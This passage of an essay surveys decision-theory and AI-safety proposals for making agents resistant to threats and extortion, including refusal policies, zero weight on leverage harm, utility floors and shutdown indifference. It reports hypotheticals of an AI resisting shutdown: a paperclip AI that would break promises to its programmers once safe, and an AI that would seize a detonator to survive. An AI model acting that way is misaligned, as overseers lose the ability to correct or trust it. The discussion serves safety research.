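# Values that disregard harm created only as leverage

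## What a threat is, and what it costs

A threat is a statement by one party that it will harm another, or something the other cares about, unless its demand is met. Ransom, blackmail and nuclear deterrence all depend on threats, and economists and strategists have worked on theories of them since the 1950s. Much of the harm that people threaten would serve no purpose except to back up the demand. For example, a kidnapper seldom wants to kill the captive but wants the family to believe he will. Harm is created as leverage when a party would not cause it if doing so could not influence anyone.

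Several writers on decision theory and AI safety have suggested that an agent could protect itself by changing how it values harm created only as leverage. It might give that harm no weight in its decisions, or it might come to care about some worthless object, so that threats target that object instead. People can rarely change their own values at will, but designers may be able to choose an AI system's values, which is one reason the discussion so often turns to AI. Other writers would keep the agent's values unchanged and have it refuse to give in to threats. Still others deny that a harm should count for less because of its origin.

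### A worked example

Tobias Baumann gives a simple example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Two parties each have $10,000, and each values money in proportion to the amount, so losing $2,000 is exactly twice as bad as losing $1,000. The first party has a button that would destroy all of the second party's money, but pressing it would cost the first party $500. The first party threatens to press it unless the second hands over $1,000.

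The threatener makes the demand, and the target faces it. The concession is whatever the target gives up to stop the threatener from acting, in this case the $1,000. If the target refuses and the threatener presses the button, that is an executed threat. Paying leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had never approached it. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* includes this as one of the conditions for extortion, and it is roughly the difference between a threat and an offer.

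| What happens | Threatener has | Target has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, or a refusal that the threatener lets pass | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| The target concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| The target refuses and the threatener presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

Only the last row destroys anything. A concession moves $1,000 from one owner to the other, while pressing the button wipes out $10,500.

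Baumann uses three ratios to judge whether such a threat is likely to work. The threatener stands to gain $1,000 and risks $500, a ratio of 2. The target would lose $1,000 by paying, and $9,000 more than that if it refused and the threatener went ahead, a ratio of about 0.11. The button does 20 times as much damage to the target as to the threatener. His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only when the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. If pressing the button cost the threatener $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and the threat would look foolish. If the demand were $9,000, the target would lose nearly as much by paying as by refusing, and might as well refuse. Many targets would meet a demand for $10 just to be rid of the risk.

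If each side cares only about its own money, the same figures can be used to calculate the odds at which each should act. A threatener that is certain to press the button after a refusal gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $500 if it doesn't, so the threat is worth making if the chance of payment is above one in three. The target loses $1,000 by paying and risks losing $10,000 by refusing, so it does better to pay if it thinks the chance that the threat will be carried out is above one in ten.

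### Credibility

Suppose the target refuses to pay. The threatener still has its $10,000, and it can either keep all of it or spend $500 to destroy somebody else's money. Destroying that money would earn it nothing, so if it acted on its interests at that moment, it would not carry out the threat. A target that can see this has little reason to pay in the first place.

The American economist Thomas Schelling made this difficulty the centre of his account of threats. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) points out that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before the refusal or after it. But beforehand it does have an incentive to bind itself, because a target that is sure of the consequences will give in and the threatener will never have to act. A commitment is a binding that others can see and rely on. The threatener might stake its reputation, sign a contract with a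 third party, or hand the threat over to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the cost. In the button case, the threatener could leave $600 with a stranger and forfeit it if it fails to press the button after a refusal. Pressing would then cost $500, and backing down would cost $600.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, gives a similar list. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or either seem or be irrational. Later game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, drew a good deal from this work. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) quotes two of the most eminent, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able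 to make firm commitments.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used the word "threat" only for cases in which someone says he will do what he "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway.

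Schelling's view also conflicts with Baumann's third condition, that a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. In Schelling's example, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash it into an old one, and may get his way if the other driver believes him. Baumann grants that he sees no fundamental obstacle to such threats. Schelling seems to be right. A threat is easier to believe when it would hurt the target much more than the threatener, but a strong enough commitment can make it believable even when it wouldn't.

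If commitments always worked, threats would only cost their targets money. On Schelling's account, a threat cannot be too large if the target believes it, because a large enough threat succeeds and the threatener never has to carry it out. A threat fails when the target does not believe it, does not receive it, or has already committed to refusing. The threat then no longer serves a purpose, and both sides want it undone, but on different terms, and a threatener that has really staked its reputation cannot simply drop it. So the threatener can end up carrying out the threat even though both sides wanted to avoid that.

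### Two separate losses

A target can therefore lose through what it concedes and through the harm done when a threatener carries out a threat. Baumann distinguishes these losses in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) because the remedy he proposes there addresses only threats that are carried out. A target that adopted it might still hand over as much money as before.

In the button case, the concession is a tenth the size of the loss if the threat is carried out, but conceding can cost more than the sum handed over. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that a target that gives in shows other would-be threateners that it can be made to pay, so the true cost of meeting a $10,000 demand may be well over $10,000. The money also makes the threatener stronger. But at least someone can use the money conceded, whereas nobody gets the $10,500 that the button destroys.

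A measure that discourages a threat can also increase the damage if the threat is carried out. Baumann gives the target its own button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's, and assumes the target is certain to press it if the threatener carries out the threat. Doing so now costs the threatener $2,500. The threatener's ratio of gain to risk drops from 2 to 0.4, and the ratio of damage done to damage suffered drops from 20 to 4.4, so the threat is far less attractive. But if the threatener carries it out anyway, the two of them lose a total of $13,500 instead of $10,500.

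### When the harm falls on someone else

So far the target has been the only victim, but threats often involve other victims. Schelling mentions a hold-up man whose rich victim is carrying no money, and who can't use his opportunity unless he takes a hostage while he waits for payment. In one of Baumann's cases, terrorists hold an American journalist and demand $1 million from the United States government. The government is the target, but the journalist would die. Here, a hostage is any being other than the target that has moral claims of its own and whose harm the threatener uses to pressure the target. It need not be captive or human.

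William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example with animals in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation. One party cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and the other does not care at all. The indifferent party can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless it receives resources, which it will spend on things the target thinks are worthless. Whether the target gives in or refuses, it will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed.

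Using the figures from the button case, suppose the threatener can spend $500 on cruelty to animals that the target would pay $10,000 to prevent, and it demands $1,000. The target's calculation is the same as before, but a refusal now puts the animals at risk, and they had no part in the decision, unlike an owner who chooses to risk his own money. The animals are moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If the threatener went ahead, they would suffer just as much even if the target had stopped caring about cruelty.

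A threatener could also threaten to destroy something the target values, or to withhold a good it could easily provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats because they think a threatener usually gets more leverage from the same resources by threatening a specific harm. They add that the law today gives people less recourse against a threat to withhold a great good than against a threat to do harm.

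### How large the problem might be

MacAskill and Moorhouse come to threats by way of a hopeful argument. They ask whether groups with very different moral views could each get most of what they want from the long-term future by trading with one another, perhaps with the help of superintelligent AI systems able to draw up contracts that nobody can break. Threats are their main reason for doubt. (A contract that nobody can break would also, one supposes, suit a threatener very well, since credibility is the thing it lacks.)

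Their arithmetic is short. Say that all future resources, put to the best use, would be worth 100 points, and that 1% of them goes instead to executed threats of the worst kind. If bads and goods weigh equally, the remaining 99% yields 99 points and the threats take away 1, which leaves 98, a fall of 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% takes away 100 points and the total is −1. More generally, if a share *f* of resources goes to executed threats and bads weigh *k* times as much as goods, the value of the future as a fraction of the best possible is

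(1 − *f*) − *kf*

and this reaches zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 100 the break-even share is just under 1%.

Much therefore depends on *k*. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. On others, there is a limit to how good things can be but not to how bad, and the good does not cancel the bad. Even someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally might find that terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them, which would have the same effect on the sum.

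The 1% is an illustration, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how many threats anyone will execute and say they have not looked into the question closely. They add that there is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely, so researchers hesitate to spread their work. Their calculation also leaves out concessions. They suggest that people with the right moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever executed.

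### The weight on harm created as leverage

To make the proposals easier to compare, let *w* be the weight that a target gives in its decisions to harm created as leverage, relative to the same harm arising in any other way. At *w* = 1 the target counts the harm in full, and at *w* = 0 it ignores the harm. This weight describes how the target decides, not how much the victims suffer.

In the button case, a target that puts the chance of execution at *p* will, on a simple calculation, pay the $1,000 demand if *w* × *p* × $10,000 is greater than $1,000, which means *wp* is greater than 0.1. If execution is certain, it pays at any weight above 0.1. A small weight protects it only against threats of limited size. At *w* = 0.05, a certain harm of $10,000 counts as $500 and the target refuses. But in the animal version, where the target's wealth does not cap the harm, the threatener could arrange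 cruelty that the target rates at $30,000, which counts as $1,500, and the target pays. At *w* = 0 it refuses every threat. A related device, which Baumann credits to Stuart Armstrong, cuts off the agent's utility function (the scale on which it ranks outcomes) at a certain level, which limits how large a threat can be.

There are four views on how an agent should treat a threatened harm. Supporters of a refusal policy keep *w* at 1, so the harm matters to the agent as much as any other, but have the agent decide in advance not to concede to threats. A zero-weight rule sets *w* to 0 in the agent's values themselves, so the agent has nothing to weigh against the demand. Baumann and others would add a surrogate goal, which is worthless to the person the agent acts for but which the agent protects as firmly as its real goals. They hope threateners will target that goal instead. On the full-weight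 view, *w* is 1 because a harm counts the same whatever its cause or motive, so the agent has to weigh it against the concession as it would any other harm.

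## The view that agents should refuse threats but go on caring about the harm

A threatener that knows its target will refuse has nothing to gain from making a threat. This is the basic argument for a refusal policy, and it doesn't require any change in what the agent cares about. An agent can still think cruelty to animals is as bad as it always did, and adopt the policy because it wants less cruelty.

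### When refusal costs less than conceding

Whether the policy is worth having depends on how often it fails. Let *q* be the chance that someone threatens a known conceder, *r* the chance that someone threatens a known refuser, and *e* the chance that a threatener carries out a threat after a refusal. A conceder expects to lose *q* times the concession, and a refuser expects to lose *r* × *e* times the harm. Refusal is therefore the better policy when

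*r* × *e* × harm < *q* × concession

In the button case, the concession is $1,000 and the harm is $10,000. If *q* is 0.9, the conceder expects to lose $900, and refusal is better as long as *r* × *e* is below 9%. If known refusers still face a threat 20% of the time, and threateners carry out 30% of refused threats, then *r* × *e* is 6% and the refuser expects to lose $600. If threateners carried out half of refused threats, the expected loss would be $1,000, and the target would do slightly better as a known conceder.

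The earlier rule, to pay if the chance of execution is above one in ten, applies to a target that already faces a threat, while the inequality applies to a target choosing a reputation. The inequality can favour refusal even if threateners always carry out their threats, provided that few of them threaten refusers. For example, if *r* is 5% and *e* is 100%, the refuser expects to lose $500.

Bluffers lose nothing by making a threat in this example, so they may go on threatening known refusers, which raises *r* but does little harm. A threatener that has committed itself to pressing the button still needs at least a one-in-three chance of payment, so it will leave the target alone once it thinks a refusal is more than two-thirds likely.

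If the demand stays at $1,000, the verdict flips as the harm grows:

| Harm if the threat is carried out | Refusal is better if *r* × *e* is below | The same, if 1 paid threat in 20 ends in the harm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9% | 13.5% |
| $30,000 | 3% | 7.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.09% | 4.6% |

In the middle column, paying always averts the harm, so a conceder never suffers it and refusal saves only money. That would make refusal an odd policy to recommend for protecting hostages. Refusal can prevent harm only if conceding sometimes leads to harm. It might, because a threatener may take the money and act anyway, or use it to threaten someone else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also raises the possibility of a "threat auction", in which several threateners outbid one another with ever larger threats against a target that can't pay them all, though Baumann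 tentatively doubts that such auctions work well. If a fraction *d* of paid threats ends in the harm anyway, the conceder expects to lose *q* × (concession + *d* × harm). The threshold for *r* × *e* then never falls below *q* × *d*, which is 4.5% in the last column, so refusal can remain the better policy however large the harm.

Refusal is harder to justify when the demand is small. Against a single demand for $10, backed by the usual $10,000 of harm, refusing is better only if *r* × *e* is below 0.09%. But a known payer may attract many small demands. If fifty people a year each ask for $10, the payer loses $500 a year, and a refuser does better if someone carries out a threat against it less than once in twenty years on average.

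### Deciding after the threat has arrived

Refusal is easy to favour in advance, but much harder once the threat has been made and refusing will bring on the harm. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, disagree about what the agent should do at that point.

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent picks the act that will cause the best results given its current situation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that this makes an agent easy to exploit, and illustrate it with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent's behavior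 perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

When the letter arrives, the causal agent reasons that the program is already running and that $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so it pays. The blackmailer ran the program because she foresaw this. An agent following evidential decision theory also pays. That theory recommends the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen.

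Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead. The agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would lead to the best results, including any effects of others predicting it. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. If the procedure's output is to pay, the blackmailer will have run the program and the agent will lose $1,000, but if the output is to refuse, she will almost certainly have left the agent alone. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

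The functional agent refuses only when refusing loses less on average than paying. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, so the agent refuses to pay $1,000. At 0.11%, the average loss is $1,100 and the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, but the loss would then be only $110, so this must be a slip.) These figures follow from the inequality above with *q* and *e* both equal to 1.

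*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI system that trades shares and a researcher who acquires its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day, but will do so only if quite sure of being paid. A causal agent would pay beforehand to bind itself to refuse. Without that commitment, it pays the ransom once the virus is out. Updateless decision theory removes this conflict. Before taking any observation into account, the agent chooses the best policy, a complete plan of what to do for each thing it might observe. It then follows that policy whatever it observes.

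Selecting policies isn't enough if the researcher works from an old copy of the agent's code. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself as a refuser after the researcher has copied it but before the researcher decides about the virus. A causal agent would decline, since nothing it does now can affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it expects to face the virus either way and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The second part of their proposal fixes this by having the agent treat its own decision and the copy's as the same decision, as functional theory later did. They admit that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed algorithm giving a different answer from the one it gives.

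An agent that refuses threats on these grounds is not necessarily kind. It refuses because refusing gets it more of what it wants, and it cooperates with others only where its cooperation affects theirs. It would take advantage of an opponent who would cooperate whatever it did. People who hoped to bargain with such an AI system would need to know whether it would keep its side of the deal, and make their own conduct depend on that. The theory also doesn't rule out making threats, although *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might hold back if it thought its own decision to extort was correlated with other agents' decisions to extort it.

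The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and thinks its advice on blackmail is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the target. The target is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks paying is obviously better, and that it doesn't matter here that people who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which threats its dispositions will attract.

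Both sides accept that an agent benefits from being known to refuse threats. That concession matters more here than the dispute over the word "rational", because the proposal is about what an agent should adopt, or what its designers should build, before any threat arrives. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* starts from this agreement and treats functional theory as a general resolution to act as one would have bound oneself to act earlier. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a causal agent can also bind itself in advance. A refusal policy therefore doesn't require functional theory, but the agent does have to stick to the policy.

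### Changing the policy or changing the values

The philosopher Alexander Pruss doubts that someone with an ordinary policy of refusing threats would keep to it. In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (2015), he imagines that John is thinking of blackmailing Patrick, whose behavior he can predict very well. Patrick has adopted a policy of never paying, but he is free to drop it, and once the blackmail arrives he will be better off if he does. John can foresee this, so the policy doesn't deter him.

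Pruss's remedy is an agent that can lower the value it places on any outcome but never raise it. Such an agent, Patrick, lowers the value of every outcome in which he gives in to a blackmailer who would have left alone someone known to refuse. He might make a solemn promise, or build a robot that will zap him painfully if he pays. When the blackmail comes, he would like to undo this but can't. He could make refusal equally painful, and so bring himself to pay, but that would leave him worse off.

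*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) similarly suggests that an AI system could publicly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by the standards of its new goals. Schwarz offers pride as the human equivalent. A man who would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit will refuse on ordinary causal reasoning, and blackmailers will tend to avoid him.

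These are changes to the agent's values, but they leave the weight *w* on the threatened harm at 1 and add a penalty for conceding. In the button case, the penalty must exceed $9,000 to make paying $1,000 worse than a certain loss of $10,000. If the threatener can raise the harm to $30,000, the penalty must exceed $29,000. A fixed penalty therefore fails against a large enough threat, much as a small positive weight on the harm does.

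Under a pure refusal policy, the agent's values stay the same, so it still tries to prevent the harm in other ways. Suppose it has refused a threat to cause $10,000 of harm, and hiring guards would cut the chance that the threat is carried out by 30 percentage points. It would pay up to $3,000 for the guards. It would also try to rescue a hostage, or look for a way to let the threatener back down. An agent with *w* at 0 has no such reason to spend anything. It also has no reason to revise its policy when refusal keeps failing, because the harm has no weight in its decision. An agent that still cares about the harm should start conceding if it finds that *r* × *e* has risen above the threshold. This makes pure refusal a less dependable deterrent, but it is hard to see how an agent could go on caring about the harm and ignore that evidence.

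### Threateners who misjudge the target

The main objection to refusal is that some threateners will wrongly expect the agent to pay. If one of them has committed itself to carrying out the threat, it will do so when the agent refuses. Refusing then leads to harm that the agent cares about and could have prevented by paying $1,000.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Every target has a reason to claim that it never pays, even if it would, so the claim alone is weak evidence. If a threatener can't tell targets apart, it has to rely on how targets generally behave, and in the button case it will threaten all of them as long as more than a third pay. A lone refuser among payers therefore deters hardly any threats, and is the only target against whom they are carried out.

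Defenders of the policy reply that the agent allowed for these failures, the *r* × *e* in the inequality, when it chose. The best available policy can still turn out badly in a particular case. The essay on commitment applies this reasoning to an extreme case adapted from MacAskill. An agent has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover its living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty unless a predictor, now long dead, expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, in which case it contains a bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees the bomb, and under functional theory it should still take the left-hand box and burn to death, because as a policy this avoids the cleaning at almost no risk. The essay calls it an empirical question whether a person could bring themselves to do this.

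The reply works if the error rate is that low. With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, the target would need to know that threats will be carried out against it less than 0.09% of the time, and it is hard to imagine what experience would justify such confidence about an unfamiliar threatener.

A target can reduce the damage by refusing only some of the time. In the button case, if the target pays at random 30% of the time, a threatener who is certain to press the button if refused still loses on average by making the threat, and the target escapes the harm in 30% of the cases where it is threatened anyway. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so even a target that paid 99.8% of the time would leave her about $1,000 worse off on average for trying. Refusing some of the time does not deter a bluffer, who loses nothing after a refusal and gains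 from any chance of payment.

Refusal could also make threats more likely to be carried out. Baumann calls a firm commitment not to give in "threatener-hostile" because it deprives threateners of gains they would otherwise have had. They may punish agents that adopt one, to discourage others from doing the same, and the punishment would harm whatever those agents really value. He doesn't regard this as decisive and allows that such commitments may prove worthwhile. A threatener might also commit first and leave the target to adapt.

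The reply about bad luck is strongest when the agent that takes the gamble also bears the loss. When a threatener misjudges a government and kills a hostage, the hostage dies as a result of a policy that protects other people, and may never have had a say in it.

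## The view that such harm should carry no weight in the agent's values

An agent that refuses a threat while still caring about the hostage has to resist a strong wish to give in, and anyone who suspects it might fail has a reason to threaten it. The alternative is an agent that minds cruelty to animals in general but not cruelty that someone commits to influence it. Such an agent would have no wish to give in, so it could refuse without needing resolve, a penalty for giving in or an unusual decision theory.

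### Ignoring harm because of its motive

The most direct design sorts harm by the reason for it. Let *G* stand for everything good in an outcome, *H* for harm with any ordinary cause, and *L* for harm created as leverage. The agent ranks outcomes by

*G* − *H* − *wL*

and the zero-weight rule sets *w* to 0. The agent would refuse even a demand for one cent backed by $10 million of cruelty, since any amount of harm multiplied by zero is still zero.

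To work out *L*, the agent has to estimate what the threatener would have done if it could not have influenced the target. How reliably anyone can identify motives is an open question, but objectives of this general type already exist. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which deals with harm that an AI system does by its own actions, proposes that the agent maximise *U* − λ*h*, where *U* is ordinary utility, *h* is the harm done compared with what would otherwise have happened, and λ sets how much extra weight the agent gives to that harm. At λ = 0 the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and will do any amount of harm for an equal benefit. The paper calls expected utility "factual" because data on outcomes are enough to evaluate it. Estimating *h* or *L* also takes a model of what causes what, so even a complete record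 of who was hurt would not be enough to tell the agent how much of the harm to disregard.

### Ignoring harm below a certain level

Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Change utility, reduce extortion* makes no use of motives. Armstrong starts from an AI whose utility *U* has no lower limit, so that a hostile AI can always threaten it with something worse. The designer picks a level *z* so low that *U* would almost never reach it by chance, incompetence or indifference, and only another AI deliberately driving *U* down would get there. The agent then maximises

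*U*′ = max(*U*, *z*)

which is the same as *U* above the floor and flat beneath it.

Suppose an agent measures its utility in dollars, is currently at $0, and has a floor at −$50,000. The table compares it with an agent that follows the motive rule. In each row, the harm is certain unless the agent pays.

| Size of the harm | Motive rule: most it would pay a threatener | Motive rule: most it would pay to stop a flood doing the same harm | Floor: most it would pay in either case |
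|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

So the floor does nothing against moderate threats. Armstrong calls it a crude hack and claims only that it reduces the impact of extortion. It works best against extravagant threats. In Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses, someone threatens an astronomical punishment that they almost certainly can't inflict. If the punishment is equivalent to losing a billion billion dollars, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an expected loss of $1 million, and an ordinary agent should pay to avoid it. With the floor, the expected loss falls to a twenty-millionth of a dollar.

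Comments on Armstrong's post suggest that a threatener could get around the utility floor by waiting until the agent has done very well and then threatening to take everything away. If the agent's utility has climbed to $10 million, it would lose $10,050,000 by falling to the floor of -$50,000, so it becomes easier to extort as it prospers. Capping utility would help, but the agent would then have no reason to produce anything better than the cap. In another comment, the agent stops growing until it is sure the threatener can't spoil things, which is also a loss.

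Armstrong was uneasy about the flatness and offered a second version, in which the agent still prefers bad outcomes to worse ones beneath the floor. A threatener has no reason to push *U* below *z* − 1, and would aim for exactly that value. One function with these properties is

*U*″ = *U*, if *U* is at least *z* − 1

*U*″ = *z* − 1 + e^(*U* − *z* + 1), if *U* is lower

The second line fits all the worse outcomes, in the right order, between *z* − 1 and *z*. None of them scores as low as *z* − 1 itself, so the threatener stops there. This creates a jump in the utility, and an agent at exactly −$50,001 would score higher if it threw away another dollar. Armstrong admits that the utility is weird around *z* but thinks the agent would almost never be there by accident. A smooth curve would avoid the jump, but then more harm would always give slightly more leverage, and a threatener who can do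 harm easily would do as much as possible.

### Leaving out any description of fates worse than death

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes keeping an exact description of human values out of the AI, to avoid outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. Such a description would also identify the worst possible outcome, which is whichever one those values rank last. Unless the AI is immune to extortion, that outcome is the most effective threat against it. An error that flipped the sign of the AI's goal would also make it pursue that outcome.

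The proposal applies to an early "Task AGI", a generally capable AI that does limited jobs for its operators. It would avoid all side effects except those the operators had approved, and nothing in it would single out the things people dislike more than death. Yudkowsky would not have it try to learn human values in general, because anything that can identify what people most want can also identify what they most dread. It might still learn from labelled examples if the labellers used the same "bad" label for death and for anything worse.

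If *V* is the human ranking and *D* is the value of everyone dying, those labels in effect teach the AI max(*V*, *D*). This has the same form as Armstrong's floor, but the floor is at extinction instead of somewhere below it. Armstrong's agent computes *U* before applying the floor, so it still contains the full ranking, while Yudkowsky's never has one. Neither design helps against a threat to kill everyone, because the AI would still strongly want to prevent those deaths.

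A reader's comment on Arbital, which carried the essay, objects that this AI would be indifferent between extinction and something worse if those were the only choices, and would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. A second comment doubts that the plan is possible, because a system can hardly learn that people value being free of pain without comparing that state with pain. The second objection seems right for an AI that learns from human choices in general, but an AI that only designs bridges could probably do its work without a concept of torture.

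### Why put the change in the values

The first argument is that giving the threatened harm no weight removes the temptation to pay. Pruss's Patrick wants to drop his policy of never paying as soon as the blackmail arrives. If he gave the harm no weight, he would gain nothing by dropping the policy. In Mechanical Blackmail, even a causal agent would keep its $1,000 if it gave the threatened loss no weight, and a blackmailer who predicted this would not threaten it.

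The second argument is that others may find indifference easier to check than a promise. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe an AI that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realise this. So it changes its goals, then rewrites its code to make its new goals easier for people to read. A group of AI systems could also submit to a shared program that inspected their code and disclosed only their goals. An agent's conduct provides further evidence, since acting against its real goals to mislead observers would set those goals back.

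A promise is also less credible from an agent that can rewrite itself. People keep promises partly to protect their reputations, but an AI that had broken its word could change its goals, show the change to its next partner and win back trust. The paper concludes that others would put less faith in such an AI's reputation. They would also look for evidence that is hard to fake, because the AI would do even better by faking the change or hiding a routine that later reversed it. This argument assumes that a system's code contains its goals in a form that others can read. Today's AI systems are trained neural networks, and nobody can read their goals this way.

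Training might also leave a system with a small weight instead of exactly zero, and a large enough threat would then still work. Combining the two designs would limit the loss. If *w* were 0.001 and the agent also had a floor $50,000 below its present position, applied before the weighting, no threat could extract more than $50.

### Identical outcomes with different values

Two animals at a clinic have the same wound and are in the same pain. One got caught in a fence, and a threatener cut the other after the agent refused to pay. Treatment costs $1 for each animal. With *w* at 0, the agent pays to treat the first but not the second, because the second animal's pain still belongs to *L*, even though the threat is over and paying the vet would not be a concession. For this agent, an outcome's value depends on how it came about as well as on what it contains.

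Expected utility theory allows an agent to give no weight to harm inflicted as leverage. Its standard axioms require an agent to be able to compare any two prospects, to have preferences that don't form cycles, and to respond consistently to probabilities. They don't specify what counts as an outcome, so an agent can treat "a wound from a fence" and "a wound inflicted as leverage" as different outcomes and value them differently without breaking any axiom. One difficulty is that the theory measures how much an agent values an outcome by placing it in gambles, and it requires that any outcome can be placed in any gamble. A lottery wheel can't deliver a wound that somebody inflicted to extort money, because the wheel would then be the cause. Some of the comparisons the theory requires therefore describe impossible situations. This is more a problem for the theorist than for the agent, whose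 choices can still be consistent.

People who write about AI often assume that a system's preferences concern only future states of the world. The motive rule doesn't fit that assumption. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, about AI systems that let people correct them, grants that preferences over future states have the advantage of reflective consistency, meaning that an agent would not, on reflection, want to replace them. It argues that other kinds of preference can have this advantage too.

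Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) is also a recent precedent for making an agent ignore a single factor. Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves, such an agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It can then do useful work without caring when somebody shuts it down. Unlike the motive rule, Thornley's proposal drops the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two prospects. But the length of a run is much easier to specify than a motive.

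Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off the beings in it are. The motive rule conflicts with this view because it treats two equally badly off animals differently when only one was hurt as leverage. Including the history of each injury in the description of the outcome doesn't remove the conflict, because that history is not part of anyone's welfare. Healing the animal hurt as leverage would make it better off and nobody worse off, but the agent would count this as no improvement. A welfarist might still build such an agent to reduce cruelty, without claiming that its utility function describes what is good. That defence works only if the agent's utility function actually deters threats.

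Most people care about how a harm came about, but they usually think a malicious injury is worse than an accidental one, which is the opposite of what the rule implies.

The floor gives both animals' wounds the same value, but it can still conflict with ordinary values, depending on how bad things can get. *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes moral views on which badness has a limit from those on which it has none. If the limit is at or above the floor, the floor changes nothing. If there is no limit, the floor understates how bad the worst outcomes are, and those outcomes matter most.

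### The rescue problem

Suppose a rescue costs *c* and would cut the chance of the harm by an amount *d*. The agent will pay for it if

*w* × *d* × harm > *c*

With *w* at 0, the left side is 0, so the agent will not spend even one dollar to prevent such harm. It would not pay $1 to open a cage and save the animals in it from $10 million of cruelty. In the button case, it would not buy a $1 cover for the button, although its own $10,000 is at stake. It would sell the threatener the only spare key to the cage for a dollar. It might still act against the threatener for other reasons, for instance if that person also endangered people for motives unrelated to leverage, but the hostage would benefit only by luck.

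*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a similar indifference as a safety measure. In its example, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wants to survive will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore considers an AI that is indifferent to the explosion. It would have no reason to interfere, but also no reason to report a faulty fuse. The designers can accept this passivity toward a bomb they planted themselves, but passivity toward a threatened hostage would defeat much of the purpose of the design.

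The floor causes the same trouble whatever the source of the harm, though only below *z*. Suppose a drought has already taken the agent with the $50,000 floor down to −$60,000, and a flood is about to do another $40,000 of damage. The agent sees no benefit in spending $1 to stop the flood. It would still take reckless gambles to get back above the floor. If offered a 1% chance of recovering to −$40,000 and a 99% chance of falling to −$1,000,000, it would count the larger loss as only −$50,000. The gamble would then average −$49,900, which it prefers to a certain −$50,000. With *U*″ it would pay the dollar to stop the flood, because larger losses again count as worse. It would still take the gamble, since *U*″ places all outcomes below the floor within a dollar of each other. The design's safety therefore depends on the designer's estimate of how bad things can get without a threatener, and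 people have little experience of the worst disasters to base that estimate on.

### Ignoring the harm only when deciding whether to concede

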